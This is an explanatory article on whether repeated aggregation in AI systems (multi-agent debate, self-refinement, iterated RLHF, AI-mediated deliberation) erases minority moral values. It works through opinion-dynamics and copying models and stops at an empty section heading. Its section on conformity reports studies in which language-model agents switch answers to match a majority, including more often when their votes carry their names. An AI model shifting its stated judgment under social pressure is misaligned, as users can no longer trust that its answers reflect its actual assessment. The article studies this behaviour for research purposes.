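# Do repeated rounds of aggregation remove minority values from AI systems?

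## What is combined, and what it means for a minority value to disappear

Many AI systems reach an answer by combining several judgments, which may come from people, copies of a language model, or both. Researchers call this step aggregation. Some systems repeat it, using the result of one round as the input to the next. A minority value here is a moral or political priority that fewer than half of the participants hold, and the question is whether it is still present after several rounds.

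In an invented example, a man promised his dying father never to sell the family house, but his sister now needs medical treatment that only the sale could pay for. Ten AI agents judge what he should do. Seven put welfare first and answer that he should sell; three put the promise first and answer that he should keep the house. Each agent reads the other nine answers and answers again. After three rounds, all ten favor selling.

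We can't tell from a count of ten to nothing what has been lost. The three may have been persuaded by an argument they had missed, for instance that the father wanted the house kept so that his children would be safe. They may simply have followed the majority, or all ten may have drifted to the answer that the underlying model gives anyway. The final text may still explain why the promise mattered, or it may leave the promise out.

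### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The text it receives is called the prompt, which can include a question, background facts, a role to play or other participants' answers. An agent is one instance of a model that gives its own judgment in a group, so ten agents can be ten copies of a single model that differ only in their prompts.

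Copies of a model can disagree even when their prompts are identical. For each next word, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one. A high sampling temperature gives unlikely words more of a chance. At temperature zero the software is supposed to take the most likely word every time, but in practice some variation remains. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five copies of one model the same prompt at temperature zero and still found disagreements. A seven-to-three split among agents may therefore come from sampling noise, from different facts or roles in the prompts, or from different underlying models. Sampling noise is a poor stand-in for moral disagreement between people, because the same agent might take the opposite position on the next call.

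The answer a model tends to give when it sees no other participant's view is its model prior.

### Four loops

In the case of the house, the loop is multi-agent debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the basic version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. The agents first answer a question independently. Software then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt, with an instruction to write an updated response. These updated responses are used in the next round.

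Du and colleagues built multi-agent debate for problems with a right answer, such as arithmetic and chess. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) applies it to everyday moral conflicts posted on a Reddit forum. Two or three models assign blame over at most four rounds, in one of two arrangements. In synchronous debate, all agents answer at once and see each other's answers only afterwards. In round-robin debate, they answer in turn, so the last agent has read every other verdict before it gives its first. An agent late in that order may never state the view it would have reached alone, which makes it hard to know whether there was a minority view for the debate to remove.

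Self-refinement needs only one model. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the model receives a task and writes a draft. It is then prompted to criticize the draft in specific terms, and it rewrites the draft accordingly. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of passes or until the criticism contains a signal to stop. Earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt, but the output is only the last draft.

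This loop combines judgments even though it has only one participant. The draft may already contain many people's judgments, as a summary of a public consultation does, and every pass adds the model's own judgment of what the text should be. A minority value appears in the draft as a passage, and it disappears when a rewrite cuts that passage or softens it until nobody who held the view would recognize it.

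Training on pooled preferences changes the model itself. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes its repeated form. Each round starts with pairs of responses, labelled to show which response in each pair is preferred. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to give every response a single score. Training then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The updated model writes the pairs for the next round.

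Developers use this loop on real products. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds for Meta's Llama 3, each with new preference annotations and synthetic text from the latest models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with users' conversations with deployed versions fed back into training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that earlier models can enter the loop either by writing the responses that people rank or by doing the ranking and selecting. When a model does the ranking, its own leanings count among the preferences.

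The arithmetic of the reward model shows where a minority can get lost. The usual rule, known as the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that response A beats response B at

1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the score. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose A. The gap in scores that fits this best is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. Now suppose instead that all 100 annotators waver, and each would choose A seven times in ten. The best-fitting gap is again 0.85. From the scores alone nobody can distinguish a firm minority of thirty from general hesitation.

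Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for such missing information, which influences the judgments but never reaches the reward model. They prove that under these conditions the scores rank responses by Borda count, meaning the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The ranking therefore doesn't reflect how much each person cares. Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 80 users each gained one unit from this change and 20 each lost ten, the group would be 120 units worse off overall, yet the change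 would win 80 of every 100 comparisons.

In the last loop, an AI merges what people have written. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains how it works. Each participant submits a short written opinion. One language model drafts candidate group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to select one statement as the output. Participants criticize that statement, and their critiques go into another round of drafting and ranking.

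For large groups, the essay also proposes merging statements in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, each producing one statement. The system would merge these statements in clusters of ten, then merge the results. If each table's statement carried only its majority's view, seating would matter a great deal. Three hundred people who share a minority value would find it in none of the 100 statements if they sat three to a table, but in 30 of them if they filled their own tables.

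A large difference between this loop and a debate between agents is that someone whose priority is missing from the group statement still holds it, and can object to the statement or refuse to endorse it. Once an agent in a debate has changed its answer, no one is left to object on behalf of its earlier answer.

### Four outcomes that look alike

The ten agents from the earlier example now each give a number from 0 to 100 for the weight the promise deserves. The seven answer 20 and the three answer 90.

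If the group averages its answers, everyone ends at 41. No agent answers 90 any longer, so the minority's position has disappeared, but the three agents who held it have moved the result 21 points away from the other seven's original answer. The figure of 41 assumes that all ten agents count equally. The result changes when agents differ in susceptibility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much an agent follows others rather than keeping its initial opinion.

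Majority domination means that the final output is the position most participants held at the start. The group ends at 20, as it would have without the three.

The winner can also be decided by chance, sometimes by design. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a debate protocol that stops as soon as more than half of the agents give the same solution. If the last round ends without such a majority, the software picks the final answer at random from the candidates. If seven of ten agents agreed at the outset, this protocol would end before any debate began. In a group with three or four camps, the random draw might decide the outcome. Even without a random draw, random variation in sampling in the first round can set the course of later ones. A minority value sometimes wins by chance, and its survival is then no evidence that the procedure protects minorities.

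Finally, the model prior may replace everyone's view. Suppose the model behind all ten agents gives the promise a weight of 10 when it answers alone. If the group ends at 10, it has reached a position that nobody held at the start.

These four results are easy to tell apart on a numerical scale, but not on a yes-or-no question. "Sell the house" is the majority's answer and the likeliest result of a random draw among the agents, and it may also be the model prior, so one debate can't show which explanation is right. Reversing the groups helps. If seven agents start with the promise and three with welfare, and the ten still agree on selling, majority domination can't be the explanation. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the group's final majority with the answer the model gives when asked directly.

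Homogenization means a fall in the variety of positions, whichever position wins. Stance entropy, which measures how evenly agents are spread over positions, is zero once all ten agents agree, as they do in all four cases.

### Losing a position and losing the reasons for it

A group can reject a minority's verdict and still keep the facts the minority knew. Wan and colleagues built their experiment around this difference. They split the background of an issue into individual facts and mark a fact as critical if omitting it could change how someone interprets or judges the issue. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting stance of yes or no. After every round, the researchers check which facts still appear in the agents' answers. They argue that agents can reach agreement by integrating the evidence or by discarding it, and the final vote looks the same either way.

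In the case of the house, suppose only the three knew that the sister herself had begged her brother to keep the promise. If the final answer recommends selling but reports her wish, it overrules the minority, but a later reader can still reopen the question. If the answer omits her wish, the reader can't know there was a question to reopen, which seems the more serious loss. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a procedure that guards against this loss, at least in part. Agents for the different stakeholders vote to accept or reject one combined proposal, and the record keeps who refused and why.

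The position can also survive without its reasons. *Who Convinced Whom* (2026) cites earlier work on agents that can appear to agree while their reasons are inconsistent. Three agents might keep answering "keep the house", but now because house prices are rising. A tally of answers would show the minority intact, even though the value that defined it has gone.

### Error, persuasion and conformity

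On a factual question, a wrong minority answer should disappear. If three of ten agents have miscalculated a sum, a debate that persuades them to correct it has worked. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that debate may expose errors but may also suppress a minority that was right. With an answer key, researchers can count how often each happens.

The cases of the promise and the sister's treatment have no answer key, so nobody can score the three agents' change of mind as a correction or count a higher rate of agreement as higher accuracy. The appropriate test is harder to state, but it has to examine how the change came about and what the result still contains.

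Some convergence passes any reasonable test of that kind. Disputes about values usually depend partly on facts. If the three had assumed that the treatment rarely works and then learned that it usually does, they could change their verdict without giving up anything they care about. They might also be persuaded by a moral argument that they accept on reflection, and a procedure that prevented this would be protecting stubbornness.

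Conformity is changing an answer because others hold a different one, whatever their reasons. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) use the social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between informational and normative influence. People yield to informational influence because they want to be right and others may know something, and to normative influence because they want to avoid conflict or win acceptance. Language models may have no such wishes, so Bito and colleagues look for the behavior instead. An agent with a stated preference for an apple must vote on whether an apple or a banana should decorate a room, after hearing that colleagues favor the banana. The ballot is anonymous in one version of the prompt and carries the agent's name in another. If the agent switches to the banana more often under its own name, new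 information can't be the reason. In a separate comparison, the prompt adds that the colleagues have seen the room's walls and lighting, which gives the agent a reason to defer to them.

Hao and colleagues separate the causes differently, using multiple-choice questions. An agent gives a first answer, then answers again from that same starting point under three conditions: alone, after seeing only the other agents' choices, and after seeing their choices and reasoning. If the agent changes its answer when alone, it was unstable to begin with. If it keeps its answer when alone but adopts another agent's choice without seeing the reasoning, it has conformed. If it changes only after seeing the reasoning, it may have been persuaded, but a bad argument can produce the same switch. These labels describe patterns of response and don't establish what happens inside the model.

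Moral questions add a difficulty that no such design removes. The seven agents' best argument is that selling the house does more good. Someone who thinks a promise binds even when breaking it would do more good has already taken that argument into account, so hearing it from seven agents adds nothing. If an agent with this view gives way, whether it was persuaded or conformed depends partly on what one considers a good reason, which the two groups already disagreed about.

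## Theory of averaging: when repeated averaging ends in one opinion

Psychologists, statisticians and mathematicians studied repeated aggregation long before language models existed. In their simplest models, an opinion is a number and each round of aggregation is a weighted average. The arithmetic shows which features of a procedure remove a minority position and which keep it.

Suppose five agents rate the importance of keeping a promise from 0 to 100. Four answer 20, and the fifth, the dissenter, answers 90. The average is 34.

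### The DeGroot model

The standard model has two origins. The social psychologist John French wanted to measure power within a group in 1956, and DeGroot (1974), a statistician, wanted a panel of experts to arrive at a shared probability estimate. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of all current opinions, including its own:

x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t).

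Here x_i(t) is agent i's opinion after round t, and w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. We can put the weights in a matrix W, with one row per agent, and write the rule as x(t+1) = Wx(t). W is the same in every round.

Suppose each of the five agents gives its own opinion a weight of 0.5 and each other agent's opinion a weight of 0.125. After one round, the dissenter moves from 90 to 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55, and the others move from 20 to 0.875 × 20 + 0.125 × 90 = 28.75. The gap shrinks from 70 to 26.25, and each later round also multiplies it by 0.375. This factor is 0.5 minus 0.125. The dissenter and any one of the other four give identical weights to the remaining three agents, so those terms cancel when one new opinion is subtracted from the other.

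The average stays at 34 throughout, because each agent's opinion enters the five new opinions with weights that add up to 1. All five agents therefore approach 34. If each agent instead gives itself a weight of 0.9 and every other agent 0.025, they still approach 34 but more slowly, with the gap shrinking to 0.875 times its previous size each round.

| Round | Dissenter, self-weight 0.5 | Other four, self-weight 0.5 | Dissenter, self-weight 0.9 | Other four, self-weight 0.9 |
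|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| 1 | 55.0 | 28.8 | 83.0 | 21.8 |
| 3 | 37.0 | 33.3 | 71.5 | 24.6 |
| 5 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 62.7 | 26.8 |
| 10 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 48.7 | 30.3 |

Many debates between agents last only three or four rounds. With the higher self-weight, the dissenter is at 71.5 after round three, so someone who checked then might conclude that the minority position had survived, when it was only fading slowly.

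*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) explains when a group that repeatedly averages its opinions reaches consensus. If every agent gives its own opinion some weight, the opinions settle. They settle on a single value from any starting opinions if and only if at least one agent influences all the others, directly or through intermediaries. The size of the weights affects how fast the group converges and on what value, but not whether it converges. A debate in which every agent reads every answer and gives it some weight meets both conditions.

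The condition fails when a group contains two closed circles. If the dissenter and a like-minded sixth agent took account only of each other, and the other four did the same, each circle would keep its own opinion. Agents that give their own opinion no weight can also prevent convergence. If two agents started at 20 and 90 and each adopted the other's last answer every round, they would swap those answers forever.

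In the connected group, as with the ten agents earlier, averaging removes the minority position but keeps its influence. The group ends 14 points above the majority's starting point, which is one fifth of the original gap and matches the dissenter's one-fifth share of the group. Whether that is a good outcome for the minority depends on what the number is used for. The 14 points are a real gain if the number sets a budget share, but if it expresses how binding a promise is, nobody in the group still thinks the promise comes close to settling the matter.

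### Unequal weights

When a group does reach consensus, each agent's initial opinion enters the final value with a certain weight, which Proskurnikov and Tempo, following French, call the agent's social power. If p_i is the social power of agent i, the final value is the sum of all p_i x_i(0). The powers add up to 1 and satisfy

p_j = p_1 w_1j + p_2 w_2j + … + p_n w_nj.

An agent is therefore powerful if powerful agents give it a lot of weight. In the group above, everyone has a power of one fifth. Proskurnikov and Tempo also give an example with three agents in a row, where each outer agent sees only itself and the middle one, and every agent gives equal weight to each opinion it sees. The middle agent's power is 3/7 and the others have 2/7 each. If the middle agent starts at 90 and the outer two at 20, they all end at 50, compared with a plain average of 43.3.

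A well-connected minority can go further. Suppose the four agents at 20 ignore each other and divide their weight equally between themselves and the dissenter. If the dissenter gives all five opinions a weight of 0.2, its power is 5/13 and the group ends at 46.9. If it keeps 0.6 for itself and gives 0.1 to each of the others, its power rises to 5/9 and the group ends at 58.9. The four reach 55, the midpoint, after one round in both cases, but the group ends above it only when the dissenter also holds on to its own opinion. In an AI system, a coordinating agent whose summary all the others read would occupy this central place, whether it held the minority or the majority view.

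At the extreme, an agent gives itself a weight of 1 and never changes its opinion. If it is the only such agent and its influence reaches everyone, the whole group converges to its opinion. If two such agents hold different opinions, the group cannot reach consensus, and the other agents' opinions settle between those two.

For questions of fact, this concentration of power is a known danger. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* proves that repeated averaging leads a growing group to the truth if and only if the most powerful agent's share of influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows. On questions of values there may be no truth to converge to, but social power still measures how much one participant's priority can shape the opinion everyone ends up with.

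Agents may also give others less weight as their own positions harden, but this preserves part of the disagreement only if the weight falls quickly enough. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) gives an example with two agents, one fixed at 20 and the other starting at 90. From round two on, the second agent gives the first a weight of one divided by the round number (a half, then a third, then a quarter), and its opinion still approaches 20. If the weight is instead one divided by the square of the round number, its opinion approaches 55.

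### Anchoring to the initial opinion

The psychologist Robert Abelson found the general drift towards agreement unrealistic. Real communities often stay divided, and in 1964 he asked "what on earth one must assume" to get that result from a model. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, supplied one answer, which was to let each agent return in every round to the opinion it started with:

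x_i(t+1) = λ_i × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − λ_i) × x_i(0).

The number λ_i is the agent's susceptibility. When λ_i is 1, the agent follows the DeGroot rule, and when it is 0, the agent keeps its initial opinion. The anchor is fixed at the initial opinion, whereas a high self-weight applies to the agent's current opinion, which earlier rounds have already shifted. With a high self-weight alone, the initial opinion therefore gradually loses influence.

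In matrix form the rule is x(t+1) = ΛWx(t) + (I − Λ)x(0), where Λ has the susceptibilities on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix. Once opinions stop changing, x(t+1) and x(t) are the same, and solving for them gives the stationary solution

x = Vx(0), with V = (I − ΛW)⁻¹(I − Λ).

This solution exists, and the group's opinions converge to it, as long as every agent either has some anchoring or is influenced by an agent that does. Each row of V sums to 1, so every final opinion is again a weighted average of the initial ones. But the weights now differ from agent to agent, so the group doesn't have to agree.

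If all five agents have a susceptibility of 0.8 and weigh all current opinions equally, V gives each agent's own initial opinion a weight of 0.36 and every other agent's 0.16. The dissenter ends at 0.36 × 90 + 0.64 × 20 = 45.2, and the others end at 0.16 × 90 + 0.84 × 20 = 31.2. The mean is still 34, but a gap of 14 remains however many rounds follow. With the self-weight of 0.5 from the earlier example, the gap would be larger, with the dissenter at 50 and the others at 30.

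Differences in susceptibility between agents matter at least as much as its general level. If the four keep their susceptibility of 0.8 but the dissenter has no anchor, all five end at 20. The dissenter's starting opinion has no effect on the result because the dissenter yields completely. This is majority domination, produced by a model that only takes averages. If the dissenter instead never moves, the other four end at 51.1. Hegselmann and Krause state that, in general, when agents influence each other widely enough, the group reaches consensus only if all agents with some anchoring agreed from the start.

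They also reproduce an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third never moves, and the other three are anchored to their starting opinions to varying degrees. The four agents end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. If the other three were not anchored, all four would end at 75.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. Proskurnikov and Tempo write that experiments with small and medium-sized groups have confirmed the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and that such confirmation is unusual for models of opinion formation.

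*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) builds a closely related rule into a simulation with twenty language-model agents. A program stored each agent's belief as a number, the language model put it into words, and the program updated the listeners' numbers. When the program pulled agents back toward their initial beliefs, stubborn camps stayed apart. Without that pull, the same camps nearly reached consensus, although their members still changed their beliefs slowly. In another run, the researchers fixed the beliefs of between 5 and 40 percent of the agents. The average belief of the remaining agents rose smoothly with the size of this minority, with no tipping point. Because the program imposed the rule, the experiment shows that anchoring still works when beliefs pass through ordinary language, but not that language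 models anchor themselves when left alone.

### Ignoring distant opinions

A minority can also persist because agents disregard opinions too far from their own. Researchers call this bounded confidence. Two groups developed it independently around 2000, as Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, recounts. In the version by Hegselmann and Krause, all agents update at once, and each takes the plain average of all opinions within a fixed distance of its own, itself included. In the version by Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, two agents meet at random. If their opinions x and x′ differ by less than a threshold, they move towards each other:

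x becomes x + μ(x′ − x), and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′),

where μ is at most 0.5. At 0.5 they meet in the middle.

With a bound of 30, none of the five agents changes its opinion under either rule. The dissenter is 70 points from everyone else, so it stays at 90 and the four stay at 20. The minority position survives but has no effect on the others, whereas plain averaging moved them 14 points toward it. With a bound above 70, every agent is within range of the others and the group converges on 34, immediately under the Hegselmann-Krause rule and gradually when agents meet in pairs.

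Larger groups have more possible outcomes. Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 agents with random starting opinions. With opinions converted to a scale from 0 to 100, a bound of 1 left 38 distinct opinions, a bound of 15 left two camps, and a bound of 25 produced consensus. Fifty runs at each of forty settings showed the same progression. Splits start with the agents at the extremes, which have neighbors on only one side and so move inward. Opinions then bunch together, and the bunches attract agents from the thinly populated areas between them until a gap opens that is wider than the bound. In their model with equal bounds, such a split never closes. Even when most agents converge in the center, a small extreme minority is sometimes left behind.

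The bound at which a group reaches consensus therefore depends on which opinions lie between the extremes. The 625 agents could agree at a bound of 25 because their starting opinions covered the whole scale. The five agents include nobody between the dissenter and the other four. If a sixth agent starts at 55 and the bound is 40, that agent is within reach of both sides. The dissenter then moves to 72.5 and next to 55, and after three rounds all six agents are at 34.6. Without the sixth agent, the dissenter would have stayed at 90 at the same bound.

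A few tolerant agents can have a similar effect. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues simulated 192 agents with a threshold of 20 and 8 with a threshold of 40, with thresholds again converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Two large camps formed at first, but the eight more tolerant agents moved between them and slowly drew them together until everyone held one opinion. Mediators between camps give a minority someone who will listen, but in these models they also cause its separate opinion to disappear.

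Who is tolerant matters even more when the two sides have different bounds. If the four agents in the five-agent example take account of anyone within 70 points while the dissenter's bound stays at 30, the four move up to 34, 45.2, 54.2 and 61.3 while the dissenter doesn't move. The dissenter is then within 30 points of them and starts to average, and the group settles at 67.1. With the bounds reversed, the dissenter drops to 34 in the first round and the group settles at 22.8. The same five opinions can therefore settle on either side of the midpoint, depending on which side has the wider bound. *Persuasion dynamics*, by Weisbuch, Deffuant and Amblard, describes this effect in large simulated groups, where agents with extreme opinions and very low bounds can prevail even when they are a very small proportion at the start. Such a procedure protects some minorities by rewarding unwillingness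 to listen, which makes it hard to defend as fair to minority values in general.

### A yes-or-no vote at the end

Many systems have to produce a decision rather than a rating. Suppose each agent votes to keep the promise if its final rating is above 50 and votes against if it is below.

Under the DeGroot rule, all five agents are at 34, so the vote is five to none against. The dissenter had raised the group's rating by 14 points, but the vote does not show this. The Friedkin-Johnsen example also produces a vote of five to none, because 45.2 is still below 50. Anchoring preserved disagreement, but only among ratings below 50. Only the confidence bound produces a vote of four to one. Someone who saw only the votes would conclude that the isolated dissenter was the only minority to survive, even though it was the only one of the three dissenters that had no influence on the others' ratings.

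The vote can also magnify a minority's influence. If the four start at 45, a vote before any discussion goes four to one against the promise. Averaging moves all five agents to 54, and the vote then goes five to none in favor. The one agent with a strong view outweighs four that were nearly indifferent, because averaging reflects how strongly each agent rates a value, while a vote counts only which side of the line each agent is on. The outcome can therefore depend on whether the vote comes before or after averaging, and on how far the majority is from the line.

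If agents exchange only yes-or-no votes in every round, they have no ratings to average, and models of copying describe them better.

### Why the result stays within the starting range

All of these models share a limit. No opinion can ever rise above the highest initial opinion or fall below the lowest.

To prove that opinions never leave their initial range, let m be the lowest initial opinion and M the highest, and suppose that after some round all opinions lie between them. Under the DeGroot rule, an agent's next opinion is a sum of terms w_ij x_j. No x_j is larger than M, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the sum can't be larger than M. By the same reasoning, it can't be smaller than m. The next round's opinions therefore also lie between m and M, and so do those of every later round. The argument also holds for the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, which only adds the agent's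 own initial opinion to the opinions being averaged, and for a bounded-confidence rule, which averages over fewer agents.

Because of this limit, the ten agents that started at 20 and 90 can't reach 10 by averaging, whatever their weights, anchors or confidence bounds, so a result of 10 would point to an outside influence such as the model prior. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) states the limit for all three kinds of model and reports that some groups of language models break it. A result within the limit doesn't rule out outside influence, because a model prior of 30 could pull the same group to 30, a result that averaging could also produce.

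### What the models assume

The mathematics requires that an opinion be a number and that the points between two opinions make sense, as they do for a forecast or a budget. But someone who thinks a promise rules out selling the house, whatever the benefits, may not recognize 55 as a weaker form of that view. A number also leaves out reasons. Two agents at 20 count as agreeing, even if one thinks promises to the dead don't bind and the other thinks this promise binds but the illness is more urgent. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe versions in which each opinion is a list of numbers, so a model could rate several values at once, but each rating would still follow the same averaging rule.

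The rules are also fixed in advance. Weights, susceptibilities and bounds may differ between agents and change over time, but they don't respond to the quality of what anyone says. In the basic DeGroot model, repetition alone moves opinions. After the first round, the four agents' ratings already reflect the dissenter's 90, but in the second round the four average in the dissenter's new rating of 55 and move again, without having learned anything. The dissenter also counts the other four as separate voices, even if they are copies of one model repeating the same reasoning.

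The equations have no term for new arguments. If the dissenter revealed in round two that the sister had asked her brother to keep the promise, a human listener might reconsider the case, but W would stay the same and the five agents would still end at 34.

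## Theory and simulation of copying and conformity

An agent that states only a verdict, such as "sell the house" or "keep the house", can keep its verdict or switch, but it cannot move partway. Models of such choices come largely from genetics and physics. In these models, a minority position can disappear by chance or because agents follow the majority out of proportion to its size.

### Copying a random agent

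Suppose two of ten agents favor keeping the house and eight favor selling. In each round, every agent picks one of the ten at random, possibly itself, and adopts that agent's answer from the previous round. The choice doesn't depend on arguments or on which answer the other agent gave.

Each agent has a 0.2 probability of picking one of the two supporters, so the expected number of supporters after the round is 10 × 0.2 = 2. In general, if k agents favor keeping the house, the expected number in the next round is also k. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

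The actual number of supporters still varies from round to round. After one round it is zero with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and then nobody is left to copy the minority answer from. If it reaches ten, the other answer is permanently lost. From any number in between, chance can take the group to zero or ten, so it eventually reaches one of them, after roughly ten rounds on average. If w is the probability that all ten end up in favor of keeping the house, the expected final number of supporters is 10w. Since the expected number never changes, 10w = 2 and w = 0.2. The minority answer therefore disappears with probability 0.8.

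Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, states the classical result that under pure copying, an option's probability of winning equals its starting share. Over a thousand separate debates, "keep the house", with a starting share of 20%, would win about 200, and the average over all debates would match the original division of opinion. Each debate would still end with one answer gone, but an evaluator who looked only at averages across debates would not detect the loss.

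Larger groups lose their minorities more slowly. Each round, the chance that two random agents disagree is multiplied by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of agents. After three rounds, expected disagreement has fallen by 27 percent in a group of ten agents and by 3 percent in a group of a hundred.

In Tanaka's own model, each agent holds a probability for every answer. A speaker draws one answer from its probabilities, and a listener shifts its probabilities part of the way toward that answer rather than copying it outright. If speakers could pass on their full probabilities, this would be DeGroot averaging, and a group of undecided agents would stay undecided. Because each speaker gives only one answer, listeners treat an arbitrary choice as evidence, and the group drifts toward agreement. Tanaka tested this with groups of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that repeatedly named an object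 using made-up labels, with no reward and no right answer. The number of interactions before consensus grew roughly with the square of the group's size, as the model predicts.

A slight lean changes the picture, and how much depends on the size of the group. For two options and a group that starts undecided, Tanaka derives the approximate probability that the favored option wins:

1 / (1 + e^(−G)), with G = mNh/α.

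Here m is the number of answers in each message, α is how far a listener moves toward what it hears, and h is the lean. At h = 0.02, an undecided agent says "sell" 50.5 percent of the time. With m = 1 and α = 0.5, selling then wins about 60 percent of the time among ten agents, 98 percent among a hundred, and almost always among a thousand. GPT-4o agents choosing between the labels "Dog" and "Cat" showed the same pattern. Either label could win in groups of eight, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". A minority value is therefore most at risk from chance in a small group of neutral agents and from the model's own lean in a large one.

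### Debate as drawing from an urn

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) introduced martingales to the theory of multi-agent debate. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, so debate changes beliefs without improving them on average.

In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of colored balls, with one color per answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After hearing the others' answers, it adds one ball of the matching color for each answer, including its own. Suppose ten identical agents each start with two "keep" balls and eight "sell" balls. On average, two of the ten answers are "keep", so each urn goes from 2 "keep" balls in 10 to an expected 4 in 20, which is still 20 percent.

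Unlike plain copying, the urn model retains earlier beliefs. If all ten agents happen to answer "sell", the share of "keep" balls drops to 2 in 20, but either of those two balls may still be drawn later. Under plain copying, the same round would eliminate "keep" permanently. Each new round also shifts beliefs less as the urns fill up, so they settle at some intermediate value. In this example, the final belief has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points around the initial 20 percent. Every agent therefore retains some inclination to keep the house, but a majority vote among the ten would almost always favor selling.

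The theorem requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it hears, itself included. Identical agents that all hear each other meet this condition in every round, because they start alike and see the same answers. Agents that hear only themselves also meet it. Choi and colleagues show that the condition can fail in sparser networks. For example, three agents stand in a row, and each starts with one ball for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. If only an agent at one end answers correctly, the agents' beliefs in the correct answer become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, counting from that end. The middle agent hears all three, but its belief of 0.4 differs from their average of 0.383.

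The assumption that agents are identical matters more for the survival of minority values than the network does. If ten agents each lean 20 percent toward keeping the house, they all hold the same view and there is no minority. Choi and colleagues also cover agents with different beliefs. If all urns are equally full and everyone hears everyone, the group's pooled belief is a martingale, meaning its expected value stays the same from round to round. An individual agent's belief need not be, so the pooled belief can be preserved while the minority's view is spread thinly over everyone. Suppose two agents start with ten "keep" balls each and the other eight with ten "sell" balls each. After one round, the two each hold 12 "keep" balls out of 20, and the eight each hold 2 out of 20. The pooled share is still 20 percent, but the two have gone from certainty to 60 percent. After another round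 their expected belief is 47 percent, so on average they now lean toward selling.

To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds of debate. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at choosing a plausible continuation of a text went from 79.0 to 78.7 percent. The task closest to a value judgment was picking which of two responses human annotators had preferred as more helpful and less harmful, and accuracy there went from 46.1 to 45.6 percent. They describe the curves as essentially flat, though it is hard to call the formal logic curve flat when accuracy fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent. Even constant average accuracy wouldn't show that minorities survived, since the average also stays the same when half the divided groups become unanimously right and the other half unanimously wrong.

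Later work treats the theorem as a baseline from which real debates can depart. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no upward drift in debates between agents running Qwen2.5-3B, but a lasting gain over voting with Qwen3-4B. In their account, an answer gains weight from both the evidence that agents find for it and the number of agents that give it. A correct minority answer overtakes a wrong majority answer if its advantage in evidence exceeds the majority's lead. If agents split seven to three with no prior lean, the minority's advantage in evidence would have to be worth more than four votes.

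In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compare the theorem with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which a single correct answer in the group is enough to raise expected accuracy. They argue that the two are compatible because debate is neutral when agents are interchangeable but can correct errors when one response carries information the others lack. Other proofs reach a similar exception by adding confidence scores that correlate with correctness, as in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), or by training agents to criticize what they read, as in *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026).

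All these exceptions rely on a signal that tracks the truth. The case of the house has no answer key for such a signal to track. If agents there give extra weight to arguments they rate as convincing, the group will presumably drift toward whichever view the underlying model already favors, which may be the minority's or the majority's.

### When repeated answers count as evidence

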